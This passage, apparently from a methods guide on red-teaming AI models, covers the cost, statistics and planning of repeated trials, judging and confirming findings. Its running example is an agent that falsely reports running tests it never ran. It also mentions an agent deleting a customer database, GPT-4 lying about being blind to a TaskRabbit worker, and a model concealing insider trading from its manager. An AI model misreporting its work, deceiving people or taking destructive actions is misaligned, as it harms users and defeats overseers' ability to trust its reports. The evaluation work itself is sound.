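These totals are approximate because models divide text into tokens differently and some produce longer replies than others. A reasoning model's hidden reasoning tokens are also billed as output. If GPT-6 Astra used 1,000 reasoning tokens per reply, the extra 3 million output tokens would add $150 and double the bill.

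Judging adds less to the cost. If Claude Opus 5.5 reads 7,000 tokens per trial (the transcript and the scoring criteria) and writes 500, scoring all 300 trials costs $11.40. A model that plays the user or invents the tool results costs more than the judge because, like the target model, it rereads the growing conversation at every turn.

With Opus 5.5 as both target and judge, one trial costs about 23 cents. The 59 trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour again, if it occurs in 5% of trials, would cost about $14. Showing that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one trial in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials in which it never appears, or $690. Confirming an ordinary finding on these models is cheap, but cost becomes a serious constraint with rare behaviours, long sessions or many findings at once.

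A monthly spending cap can stop a job that the per-minute limits allow. On OpenAI's lowest paid tier, the Astra run needs only 24 minutes of token capacity, but its $144 cost exceeds the $100 monthly cap. The job would stop after about 208 trials unless the account moved to a higher tier first, which normally happens once the customer has paid $50.

### Why long conversations cost more than their length suggests

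The model retains nothing between requests, so the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. In a ten-request trial, the investigator pays for the first message ten times.

Let S be the number of tokens in the opening prompt, d the number that each turn adds, and k the number of requests. The input tokens add up to

S + (S + d) + (S + 2d) + … + (S + (k − 1)d) = kS + d × k(k − 1)/2.

In the example, the opening prompt has 2,000 tokens. Each turn adds a 200-token reply and a 200-token tool result, so d is 400. Ten requests use 10 × 2,000 + 400 × 45, or 38,000 input tokens, plus 2,000 output tokens. The finished transcript has 5,800 tokens, so an investigator who estimated token use from saved transcripts would underestimate it by a factor of almost seven.

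Doubling the session to 20 requests triples the total to 120,000 tokens. The harness could save money by dropping old turns, but the agent might then lose the evidence that it never ran the tests, and a false report caused by missing history would be a different finding.

### Ways to stretch the budget

OpenAI and Anthropic charge half price for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Batching works well for single-turn prompts and for judging saved transcripts, but not for agents, because each request an agent makes contains the result of the previous one. A ten-request trial would therefore need ten batches in a row.

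One way around this is to save the first nine turns of a session and sample only the final reply. For Opus 5.5, 300 such requests cost $7.92 at the normal price and $3.96 in a batch, compared with $57.60 for full trials. But these samples measure only the rate of false reports given that history. If the agent decided at turn five not to run the tests, every sample starts after that decision, and the rate could be 80% even if the agent rarely makes that decision.

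With batches, testers also can't decide after each result whether to stop. For a single-turn prompt, a fixed plan of 30 batched trials costs as much as 15 ordinary ones. The sequential test with rates of 2% and 20% takes an average of about 12 ordinary trials if the true rate is 20% and 19 if it is 2%. Batching is therefore cheaper on average for false findings and slightly more expensive for real ones. A finding and its control condition should run in the same mode, in case the provider serves batches on different hardware.

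For agents, prompt caching usually saves more. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. On Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.05 times. Of the 38,000 input tokens in each trial, only 5,600 are new, and the other 32,400 repeat earlier text. If every request qualifies for caching, the input for one trial costs

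(5,600 × 1.25 + 32,400 × 0.05) × $4/1,000,000 = $0.034,

compared with $0.152 without it. The total for 300 trials falls from $57.60 to about $22. Anthropic also leaves cached reads out of its input limit, so under a limit of 200,000 input tokens a minute, the input would need about 8 minutes instead of 57.

Caching can influence which variants an investigator tests, although it doesn't make repeated trials less independent. A variant with a new system prompt can't reuse the cached text, so an investigator trying to save money may keep the same opening in every variant and test a narrower range of situations than intended.

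Asking for shorter answers saves output tokens and shrinks the history that the harness resends. But adding "answer in one sentence" changes the prompt, and an agent with no room to list what it did may be more likely not to mention that it didn't run the test. The investigator should add this instruction only if the original finding used it. A hard limit on reply length is safer if it is set well above the longest expected reply, so that it doesn't cut anything off.

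With OpenAI, the maximum reply length also affects speed. OpenAI counts each request as the larger of that maximum and an estimate based on the text sent. If the harness allows 20,000 tokens per reply, the 3,000 requests count as 60 million tokens and take 120 minutes at 500,000 tokens a minute. With a maximum of 4,000, they take about 26 minutes. Anthropic counts only the output tokens the model writes, so a high maximum doesn't slow the requests.

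A cheaper judge can screen transcripts before a stronger one reads them. Suppose 30 of the 300 transcripts show the behaviour, and Haiku 5.5 flags 95% of those and 20% of the clean ones. Opus 5.5 then has to judge only about 83 transcripts, and the total cost of judging falls from $11.40 to $3.42. If Opus has a sensitivity of 90% and the two judges' errors are independent, the pair finds 85.5% of real occurrences. Opus can't recover occurrences that Haiku misses, so Haiku's cutoff should be set to flag borderline transcripts. The investigator also has to correct the observed rate for the pair's combined error rates.

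The largest saving comes from replacing the target model. Haiku 5.5 costs one fortieth as much as Opus 5.5. Its results aren't evidence about Opus, but running it is a good way to check whether the simulated tools work, the variants make sense and the judge's instructions are clear.

### Trials that never finished

A busy provider may return an error in the middle of a trial. If the harness records that trial as not showing the behaviour, the measured rate falls for reasons unrelated to the target model.

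An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), a 400-run study of how consistently models carry out security tests, reported server errors as safety refusals. In the study's 100 runs of Claude Sonnet 4, 91 of 1,135 API calls failed because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The harness retried rate-limit errors but not overload errors, which it logged as refusals, and 39 of the 100 runs ended early. An audit of the full logs later found the same server message in every overload error. The failed calls also returned in about half a second, while real replies took two seconds or more.

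Claude fully succeeded in 61 of the 100 runs. All 58 runs without an overload error succeeded, and so did three that recovered from one. The 61% therefore mostly reflects server availability. It counts interrupted runs as failures, so the errors bias it. Erdem argues that they don't because their cause was external, but that would hold only if the estimate left those runs out. The errors were also clustered. After one failed call, the next call in the run failed 88% of the time. Success on one of the tasks fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50, a drop that could have been mistaken for a change in the model without the error logs.

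Leaving out interrupted trials can introduce a different bias, because longer trials have more chances to be interrupted. Suppose the bug-fixing agent makes ten requests when it runs the tests and five when it skips them and gives a false report. Its true rate of false reports is 20%, and 5% of requests fail and are not retried. About 60% of the honest trials finish, and 77% of the dishonest ones. Counting the unfinished trials as honest gives an estimated rate of 15%, and dropping them gives 24%.

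Retrying the failed request and continuing the trial avoids both errors. OpenAI advises waiting at least the time given in the error message, plus a small random delay so that parallel programs don't all retry at once. If the message gives no time, the program should wait longer after each failure. Failed requests still count towards the per-minute limit. Retries can also multiply. If the harness makes five attempts and the provider's software library makes three for each, one call can become 15 requests.

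When a customer reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, the API returns the same general type of error as for a temporary rate limit, but retrying won't work until the next month unless Anthropic raises the limit. The harness has to check the more specific error code and stop retrying if the customer has reached the cap.

An investigator can fix the treatment of each outcome before the runs begin.

| What happened | What to do | How to count the trial |
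| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary rate-limit or overload error | Wait, then retry the failed request | By its eventual result |
| Timeout or error after the last retry | Save the partial transcript | Missing |
| A filter outside the model blocked the request or reply | Record the block separately | Missing, if p describes the model itself |
| The service fell back to another model | Record which model replied | Missing for the original target |
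| The target model itself refused | Nothing | A completed trial without the behaviour |

Missing trials are rarely a random sample. A filter that looks for harmful text is most likely to block the replies that would have shown harmful behaviour. In the bug-fixing scenario, a slow test command may cause more timeouts than the fast one in the control condition, so the two conditions lose different kinds of trials. The investigator should report the number missing from each condition.

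Missing trials also leave a range of possible results. If 30 of 300 trials show the behaviour, 240 don't and 30 are missing, the full set would have shown it in between 10% of trials (if none of the missing ones did) and 20% (if all of them did). The usual interval for sampling error widens this range further. If the conclusion is the same at both ends, the missing trials don't matter much.

### Permission to test

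Red-teaming prompts can look like misuse, and a provider may suspend the account that sends them. A suspension halfway through a study leaves gaps that are hard to repair, because it is most likely to come during the most harmful-looking prompts. If the investigator tested the finding before running the control condition, there may be nothing to compare the results with. Interleaving the two conditions and saving every raw reply outside the provider's system both protect against this.

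OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give approved outside researchers free API credits. These credits don't by themselves permit prompts that the provider's usage policy forbids, so an investigator also needs to ask the provider whether the planned tests are allowed.

Other programmes control access to particular models. OpenAI's price list includes specialised cybersecurity models in its Daybreak programme. It also includes a life-sciences model, gpt-rosalind-research, which OpenAI limits to approved internal research. The two Daybreak model names are not pinned to fixed versions, and OpenAI will redirect them as new models come out. A finding on a restricted model also needs separate confirmation on the public model, which may have different training or filters.

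Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that such programmes are a poor substitute for independent access, because the company chooses who takes part and funds too few of them. They proposed that developers commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect it from account suspension.

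An attacker can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Vetting in advance would help a confirmation study more, because even if an appeal restores the account a month later, the provider may have changed the target model by then, and the investigator would have to run both conditions again.

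## How should a fixed budget be split between discovery and follow-up?

Every rerun of an old prompt uses a query that could have tested a new prompt. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* describes the same problem for attackers, who have to balance breadth against depth with limited time and tokens.

The argument for breadth is that a prompt nobody tries can't produce a finding. Trying each prompt once is also enough to measure the average success rate of a set of prompts. One paper generated 384 prompts, because 384 yes-or-no results estimate an average to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, and ran each one 50 times against GPT-4o. One run of each would have given the average to that precision. The other 18,816 runs helped measure how often each individual prompt succeeded.

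Follow-up is needed because a single try can't distinguish a prompt that usually works from one that rarely does, which is also the problem behind the winner's curse. In the 50-run measurements, most prompts had success rates near zero and a smaller group had much higher ones, a pattern that one pass through the prompts couldn't have shown. The paper suggests that repeated trials of a few prompts may be more useful than single trials of many when the goal is to exploit one particular weakness. It also reports that the estimates had settled by 50 repeats, although a prompt that succeeds in 25 of 50 runs still has a 95% Wilson interval from 37% to 63%.

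A red-teamer can run most prompts once and repeat only the ones that produced a possible finding.

### Dividing 1,000 queries

In the screening example, 2% of scenarios produce a false test report half the time and the other 98% do so 1% of the time. Suppose a tester can run 1,000 single-query trials, wants to find the scenarios that do so half the time, and counts a finding as confirmed if it recurs in at least two of five reruns.

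One plan is to try each scenario once and rerun every hit five times. A single try produces a hit with probability 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 1.98%, so each new scenario uses an average of 1 + 5 × 0.0198 = 1.099 queries. The budget covers about 910 scenarios, which produce about 18 hits. About half of those hits come from scenarios with a 50% hit rate, and the reruns confirm 81% of that half, or about 7.4. Follow-up uses only about 90 of the 1,000 queries.

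The other plan is to run 200 scenarios five times each. Only four of them will be 50% scenarios, and about 3.3 of those will produce two or more hits. Almost the whole budget goes to running 1% scenarios five times each.

The advantage of single tries depends on the population of scenarios and on how much of the budget each new scenario uses. The table gives the expected number of high-rate scenarios that each plan confirms with 1,000 queries.

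| Assumptions | One try each, five reruns per hit | Five runs of every scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of scenarios have a rate of 50% | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.2% of scenarios have a rate of 50% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2% of scenarios have a rate of 10% | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| As in the first row, but each new scenario uses ten extra queries to set up | 0.7 | 1.1 |

When high-rate scenarios are ten times scarcer, both plans confirm about a tenth as many, and the first plan, which starts with single tries, still confirms more. More than a third of the second plan's confirmations are now wrong, because it passes an average of about 0.2 of the 1% scenarios by luck. About 1% of the first plan's confirmations are wrong, because it reruns a scenario only after a hit.

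When the behaviour is rarer, at 10%, neither plan works, because five reruns are too few to recognise it. If the tester extends the follow-up to 30 reruns and still requires two hits, the budget covers about 740 single tries and confirms 1.2 of the 10% scenarios and 0.3 of the 1% ones. Running 33 scenarios 30 times each would confirm 0.5 of the 10% scenarios and 1.2 of the 1% ones. Breadth first is still better, but follow-up now takes about a quarter of the budget instead of 9%.

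The best split changes when scenarios take queries to set up. A scenario with its own project files and simulated tools may need several test runs before the harness works. After that, a tester gets more from running it five times than from abandoning it after one miss. With these occurrence rates, the two plans do equally well when each new scenario uses about three extra queries.

### When to give up on a hit

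Two papers on biased coins analyse a general form of this problem. In *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012) imagine an endless supply of coins, a known share of which are "heavy", meaning they land heads more often. They prove that always tossing the coin that currently looks most likely to be heavy is the fastest way to identify one heavy coin.

In the screening example, a hit multiplies the odds that a scenario has a 50% hit rate by 0.5/0.01, or 50, and a miss multiplies them by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. A scenario that misses on its first try is less promising than an untried one, so the tester moves on. A scenario that hits is worth rerunning until it has missed six times in a row. Its multiplier is then 50 × 0.505⁶, or about 0.83, so an untried scenario is more promising. A second hit in a row raises the probability that a scenario has a 50% hit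 rate from about half to 98%.

The proof assumes that the tester wants only one heavy coin and knows both rates and the share of heavy coins, but a red-teamer wants many findings and knows none of these numbers. In *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016) develop methods that need less of this knowledge. They also show that if heavy and light coins have similar rates and a share α of coins are heavy, tossing every coin the same number of times can take about 1/α times as many tosses as an adaptive method. Choosing that number well reduces the difference, but the adaptive method still needs fewer tosses.

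With α at 2%, 1/α is 50, but the penalty in the first row of the table is only a factor of 2.3 because rates of 50% and 1% are easy to tell apart. It would be much larger for a tester trying to separate 3% scenarios from 1% ones.

### Going back to prompts that looked safe

A tester can also spend queries on prompts that have not yet produced a failure. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Keita Broadwater and Akin Broadwater measured how many failures a quick pass misses and whether a tester can guess which prompts will produce them. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, on two small open-weight models at a temperature of 0.2. They tried each prompt five times, then 150 more times in a separate run.

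| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe responses in the 5-trial run | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses in the 150-trial run | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 trials | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 trials | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with a failure only in the 150-trial run | 790 | 214 |

The longer run used 854,100 responses per model instead of 28,470. It changed Qwen's measured failure rate by only 0.04 percentage points, so it was a waste for someone who wants only the overall rate. But it doubled the number of Qwen prompts known to fail. Of the 4,923 prompts that had not failed in the first five trials, 16% failed at least once in the next 150.

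Broadwater and Broadwater then tried to predict which of the clean prompts would fail. They represented each prompt by features of its text, such as length and readability, and by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. They trained a classifier on the five-trial results and used it to score prompts whose underlying intents were not in its training data. Among the tenth of Qwen's clean prompts with the highest scores, 201 of 493 (41%) failed in the longer run, which is 2.54 times the rate for prompts chosen at random (95% interval 2.30 to 2.81). For Gemma, the ratio was 1.87.

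A tester can get most of this benefit without a classifier. Ranking each clean prompt by its similarity to its five closest known failures gave ratios of 2.40 and 1.68. Failures cluster by subject, so a prompt that closely resembles a known failure is worth more reruns than one that doesn't. Choosing the longest prompts isn't reliable, since it did worse than random for Qwen (0.82) and better for Gemma (1.64).

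The judge's errors make these numbers less reliable. A prompt counted as a hidden failure if the judge flagged even one of its 150 responses, and the judge's yes-or-no verdicts matched one researcher's on only 80% of 200 responses. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean response in 1,000 at random, 14% of perfectly safe prompts would look like hidden failures. Random errors were probably less common than that, because the same judge flagged only 3.8% of Gemma's clean prompts over the same number of trials. Errors that recur on particular prompts would be harder to spot, and a classifier trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to predict them.

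The ranking also did better in a smaller test on 313 prompts from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, but each condition had between 2 and 21 hidden failures, too few to measure the size of the effect.

Even with good ranking, deep reruns take many responses for each failure they find. The five-trial run found one failing Qwen prompt for every 37 responses. Rerunning the top tenth took 150 responses per prompt and found one hidden failure for every 368 responses. Stopping each prompt at its first failure would still have taken at least 218 responses per hidden failure, because 292 prompts never failed. A red-teamer who can easily write more prompts should therefore write them. Deep reruns make sense when the list of prompts is fixed, for example because it covers situations that a developer has promised to check, or when a failure in one of those situations would be serious even at a very low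 rate. Three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth, so a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe.

### Thompson sampling

In the plans so far, the tester sets the rules in advance. The tester can instead let each result influence the choice of the next trial. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Each prompt is one machine, or arm, and each hit is a payout.

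William Thompson proposed a popular method in 1933. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) sets out the version for yes-or-no results, which uses the Beta distributions introduced earlier to describe uncertainty about each prompt's rate:

1. Give every prompt the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1).
2. Draw one random rate from each prompt's distribution.
3. Run the prompt with the highest draw.
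4. Add 1 to its first parameter after a hit, or to its second after a miss, and return to step 2.

Suppose prompt A has three hits in four trials, prompt B has none in four, and prompt C is untried. Their distributions are Beta(4, 2), Beta(1, 5) and Beta(1, 1). A has the highest draw 66% of the time, C 33% and B 1%. A greedy rule, which always runs the prompt with the highest estimated rate, would choose A and might never try C. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) makes the same comparison. The draw in step 2 is a plausible value of the rate itself, and the tutorial warns against the common mistake of reading it as a simulated hit or miss.

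### A replay of airline conversations

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested the method on recorded conversations between a simulated airline customer and an agent built on GPT-4o. The records covered 70 scenarios, such as booking and cancelling flights, with 6 to 17 trials each and 824 in total. When a selection rule picked a scenario, the software revealed one of that scenario's recorded results, so the researchers could compare rules on the same data without running new trials.

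They scored each scenario's impact from 1, if the agent only looked something up, to 5, if it was supposed to take an irreversible action. Their version of Thompson sampling multiplies each scenario's draw by its impact score and picks the scenario with the highest result. A second version also uses facts known in advance, such as whether the scenario involves a payment. After every trial, it predicts each scenario's failure rate from all the results so far and gives that prediction the weight of two trials.

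The table gives each rule's total of impact-weighted failures as a percentage of the most that anyone could have collected from the same records.

| Rule for choosing the next trial | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each scenario in turn | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest observed failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
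| Thompson sampling with impact | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| The same, with facts known in advance | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

Most of the headline gap at 50 trials, 86% against 25%, doesn't come from Thompson sampling. The third rule reached 82% without it. That rule multiplied the observed failure rate by the impact score, treated untried scenarios as certain to fail, and chose at random a tenth of the time. Thompson sampling's random draws from Beta distributions helped more at 300 trials, adding about eight percentage points. By 700 trials, the records were nearly exhausted and all four adaptive rules had collected almost everything.

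The agent also failed much more often than most red-teaming targets misbehave. The reported costs and failures per dollar imply that it failed in roughly 42% of trials, so an adaptive rule could identify productive scenarios after one or two tries. If a behaviour occurs in only 1% of trials, 50 trials would usually produce no hits, leaving the rule no information about which scenarios are more productive.

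A bigger problem for red-teamers is that the objective gives full credit for repeats of the same failure. If the agent always botches an irreversible action in one scenario, a rule can run that scenario ten times and score 50 points, the same as for ten different failures. The rule that took scenarios in turn used its first 50 trials on 50 different scenarios and would have found failures in about 22 of them. The best Thompson rule found about 44 failures, but its score doesn't show how many scenarios they came from. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't mean finding a wider variety of them.

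Their results also come from one set of records and an older model, and the rankings depend on impact scores that the researchers set by hand. If a score is too low, the rule will give too few trials to a scenario that matters. They warn that a scenario with few trials has not been examined enough to be considered safe.

A red-teamer who uses Thompson sampling should remove a prompt from the pool once it passes the confirmation rule. When the pool has many untried prompts, Thompson sampling also puts off nearly all follow-up until it has tried almost every one. For example, with 900 untried prompts at Beta(1, 1), at least one will almost always draw a rate above 99%, and a prompt with one hit in one trial has only a 0.2% chance of drawing a higher rate than all of them. Treating "try a new prompt" as a single arm, with its own record of hits and misses, avoids this delay.

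### Successive halving

Thompson sampling chooses trials one at a time, which is awkward for a tester who runs 20 in parallel. Successive halving works in rounds instead. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes the procedure, which Karnin and colleagues introduced in 2013. The tester divides the budget equally between rounds. In each round, the tester gives every remaining option the same number of trials, then drops the worse half, and repeats this until one option is left. With n options and a budget of B trials, there are log₂ n rounds, and each option in a round with m remaining options gets B/(m × log₂ n) trials.

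For 16 findings and 320 trials, this means four rounds of 80 trials.

| Round | Findings left | Trials each in this round | Total trials each so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 35 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 75 |

An equal split would have given each finding 20 trials. Halving gives the last two findings 75 trials each and drops the weakest eight after five trials each. All 80 trials in a round can run at the same time, and the only calculation needed is sorting the findings.

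*Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) calls the method near-optimal for picking the single best option on a fixed budget when results are equally noisy for every option. Yes-or-no results don't meet that condition, because their variance is about 25 times higher at a rate of 50% than at a rate of 1%. The paper extends the method to unequal variances.

Halving's more serious limitation for confirming findings is that it aims to keep only the most frequent ones. If 12 of the 16 findings are real, it still drops at least four of those 12 in the first round. It suits an investigator who can study only one or two findings and wants the most frequent. An investigator who wants every real finding should instead drop only those that miss a set standard, however many that is.

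Halving doesn't suit the discovery stage either. With 1,000 prompts and 1,000 trials, each of the ten rounds would have 100 trials, too few for the first round to run every prompt once.

### Why adaptive trials give misleading rates

All these methods are designed to find failures, and the same trials can give a badly wrong estimate of how common those failures are. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes red teaming, which gives evidence of failure modes "without estimating their prevalence", from auditing, which estimates a property defined beforehand.

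To estimate an average occurrence rate, the investigator should use only trials chosen without regard to earlier results, such as the first pass through the scenarios. In the 1,000-query example, the true average across all scenarios is 1.98%. The 910 single tries produce about 18 hits, which gives the correct estimate. The 90 reruns add about 23 hits, because half of them go to scenarios with a 50% occurrence rate. Dividing all 41 hits by all 1,000 queries would give 4.1%, about twice the true average. In the airline replay, about 87% of the first 50 trials under the best Thompson rule were failures, although the agent failed only about 42% of the time overall.

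Adaptive selection can help with estimation if it is designed for that. Hartmann and colleagues audited how much better a model's scores separate toxic from harmless comments for one social group than for another. Their software trains two stand-in models that match all the answers received so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest. It then queries the comments on which the two disagree most. It needed an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for sampling in fixed proportions from each group. The researchers had deliberately given that model a large gap. In a similar test on biographies with GPT-4.1-mini, which they hadn't altered, the figures were 340 and 1,748. The software corrects for the bias that selection introduces, but it needs a large pool of labelled texts.

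The estimated rates for individual prompts can also be wrong, and in either direction. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give an example with three trials. Suppose two prompts both have a true rate of 50%. The tester runs each once, then gives the third trial to the one with the better result, or to the first prompt if they tie. The first prompt has three possible outcomes:

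- It hits (50% of the time) and gets another trial, so its average estimate is 75%.
- Both prompts miss (25%) and it gets another trial, so its average estimate is 25%.
- It misses and the other prompt hits (25%), so it gets no more trials and its estimate stays at 0%.

The overall average is 0.5 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% + 0.25 × 0%, or 43.75%, which is too low. The second prompt's estimate has the same average. A prompt with a lucky start gets more trials, which pull its estimate back towards the true rate, but one with an unlucky start gets fewer, so its estimate stays low. Nie and colleagues prove that this underestimation happens with many common selection rules, including Thompson sampling.

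Their result applies to a prompt and a number of trials fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, point out that it could falsely reassure practitioners. Early stopping and the winner's curse both push estimates up, while choosing trials adaptively pushes them down, so the total error can have either sign when a search involves all three. A red-teamer therefore can't assume that a rate from an adaptive search is conservative.

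Nie and colleagues developed a statistical correction and compared it with the simpler remedy of using separate data, for example a fresh batch of runs after a finding passes. In the 1,000-query example, reserving 30 runs for every confirmed finding lowers the number of scenarios the tester can try from 910 to about 745, and the expected number of confirmed 50% scenarios from 7.4 to 6.0, but it gives an unbiased estimate of each finding's rate, with an interval of about 17 percentage points either side.

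## When does a finding justify deeper analysis?

An investigator might need two weeks to learn why the bug-fixing agent reports running tests it never ran. Whether to spend that time depends on how likely the finding is to be real, how much harm the behaviour does, what a study of its cause could change, and what resources the study would need.

### Comparing benefit and cost

Let q be the probability that the finding is real, C the cost of the deeper analysis, and V its value if the finding is real. Studying a real finding gains V − C, and studying a false one loses C, so the expected gain is

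q(V − C) − (1 − q)C = qV − C.

The study is worth starting if q, the probability that the finding is real, is greater than C/V, where C is the effort the study takes and V is its expected benefit if the finding is real. Both C and V can be measured in hours of work. Suppose the study takes 80 hours and, if the finding is real, has a 50% chance of leading to a fix that saves developers and users 400 hours. V is then 200 hours, and the threshold for q is 80/200, or 40%.

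The hours lost to each error give the same threshold. Pursuing a false finding wastes 80 hours, and dropping a real one forgoes a net gain of 120 hours. The threshold is therefore 80/(80 + 120), or 40%. The inputs are rough guesses, so the threshold is a judgement too. Writing them down at least lets a colleague dispute a specific input, such as the 400 hours, rather than the conclusion.

### When ten more runs are worth buying

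Suppose the tester has seen the false test report once and puts q at 25%. The tester can base such an estimate on the share of earlier findings that held up (five of 26 passed verification in the search by Bhatt and colleagues). To simplify the arithmetic, assume that a real finding occurs in 20% of trials and that judge errors produce hits in 2% of trials for a false one.

Starting the study now would lose 30 hours on average, because 0.25 × 200 is only 50. Setting the finding aside gains nothing. The investigator could instead buy ten fresh runs and start the study only if at least two are hits. A real finding passes that test 62% of the time and a false one 1.6% of the time, so the expected gain is

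0.25 × 0.62 × 120 − 0.75 × 0.016 × 80 ≈ 18 hours.

Ten runs cost a few dollars and perhaps an hour of reading, so they are well worth buying.

If the investigator has already run 30 fresh trials and seen six false reports, q rises from the same 25% to above 99.9%. Even if the next ten runs produced no false reports, q would still be 99.7%, far above the threshold. No result from those ten runs could change the decision, so they would be useless for this purpose even if they used none of the query budget.

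That 99.9% accounts for random judge errors but not for harness faults, so the investigator would learn more from an hour reading the raw logs, or from a control condition, than from another ten runs.

### Severity and frequency

V depends on how much harm the behaviour does as well as how often it occurs. Suppose people use the agent for 10,000 sessions a month, and a study again takes 80 hours and has a 50% chance of leading to a fix. In 60% of sessions, the agent writes dates in the wrong format, and the user loses half a minute. Users lose 50 hours a month in total, so the study would save them an average of only 25 hours for each month a fix would be in use. One line in the system prompt might solve the problem without anyone learning its cause.

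In another session, the agent deleted a customer's database, which took 400 hours to restore. If this happens at a rate of r, the fix would save an expected 0.5 × 10,000 × r × 400, or 2,000,000r, hours a month. Within a month, the study would save more time than it takes if r is above one in 25,000.

The investigator would learn almost nothing about a rate that low from ten reruns. The sensible first step is to check the original log for the deletion command and its result. If both are there, the deletion happened, but the investigator still doesn't know how often it would happen again. The investigator may have to begin the study by looking for a variant in which deletions are common enough to examine.

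A behaviour can also be frequent and alarming to read about but do little harm. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin et al., 2026), a survey of automated security testing, points out that a yes-or-no jailbreak verdict can't distinguish a prompt that reproduces a public tutorial from one that gives an attacker a new capability. It recommends a draft severity scale that separately scores capability gain, breadth, ease of use as a weapon and ease of discovery. If the capability gain is zero, the finding stays in the lowest band, however reliably the prompt works.

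### Rules to fix before the runs

The investigator can turn the threshold into rules before seeing any results. This table uses the bug-fixing example, with q starting at 25% and a threshold of 40%.

| Result of ten confirmation runs | Probability that the finding is real | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two or more hits | 87% or more | Proceed to deeper analysis |
| One hit | 35% | Collect ten more trials, then proceed if there is at least one more hit |
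| No hits | 4% | Record the transcript and the counts, and set the finding aside |
| Any result, if people could suffer serious harm before the runs finish | Not yet known | Report at once, marked as unconfirmed, and continue the runs |

These rules send 86% of real findings and 5% of false ones to deeper analysis. One hit leads to ten more trials because q is then 35%, close enough to the threshold for the new results to determine whether deeper analysis is justified. After two hits in 20 trials, q is about 46%.

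A different V would change the rules. If the false reports came from an agent that tests medical software, V might be 2,000 hours instead of 200. The threshold would then be 4%, and even ten misses, which leave q at 4.2%, wouldn't quite justify setting the finding aside. If V were only 90 hours, the threshold would be 89%, and two hits would no longer be enough. If the starting estimate of q were 50%, a single hit would raise it to 62%, and the investigator could proceed without the second batch.

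The decision in the last row depends on a different pair of errors. A false alarm takes the developer a few hours to check, while a delay could let an attacker use the flaw or let the agent delete more data. The investigator should still read the log before reporting, because that takes minutes and reveals many harness faults.

### Anecdotes and measured rates

Research on scheming, meaning an AI system "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", has prompted a dispute about how much a single striking transcript proves. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that the field relies too heavily on anecdotes. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers recorded such feats but didn't work out how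 often an animal that knew 132 signs would produce an apt pair by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that apes could learn language, and he recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. When he counted the signs and replayed the videos, he found that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange, and that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it.

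Summerfield and colleagues take their AI example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which reports that the model hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) and falsely claimed to be blind. They note that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model. Nobody published the prompts or the transcript, so readers can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie. Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurred, and in what circumstances, alongside any example.

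People usually reply that one transcript is enough to prove a behaviour possible. In a study that Summerfield and colleagues quote, a model managed a simulated stock portfolio, traded on an insider tip and sometimes misled its manager about it. The researchers called the result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases. But they compare a single anecdote to one bad line call by a tennis player, which could be cheating or a mistake. The opponent could tell which it was only from a pattern of such calls.

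One complete transcript of a false report is enough to refute a developer's claim that an agent never misreports test results. But showing that a behavior is possible means little on its own, because sampling gives almost any text some chance of appearing. A transcript means more if it turned up in 20 discovery runs than in two million, so even an existence proof should come with the number of runs behind it. It also needs a complete record, which the TaskRabbit story lacks.

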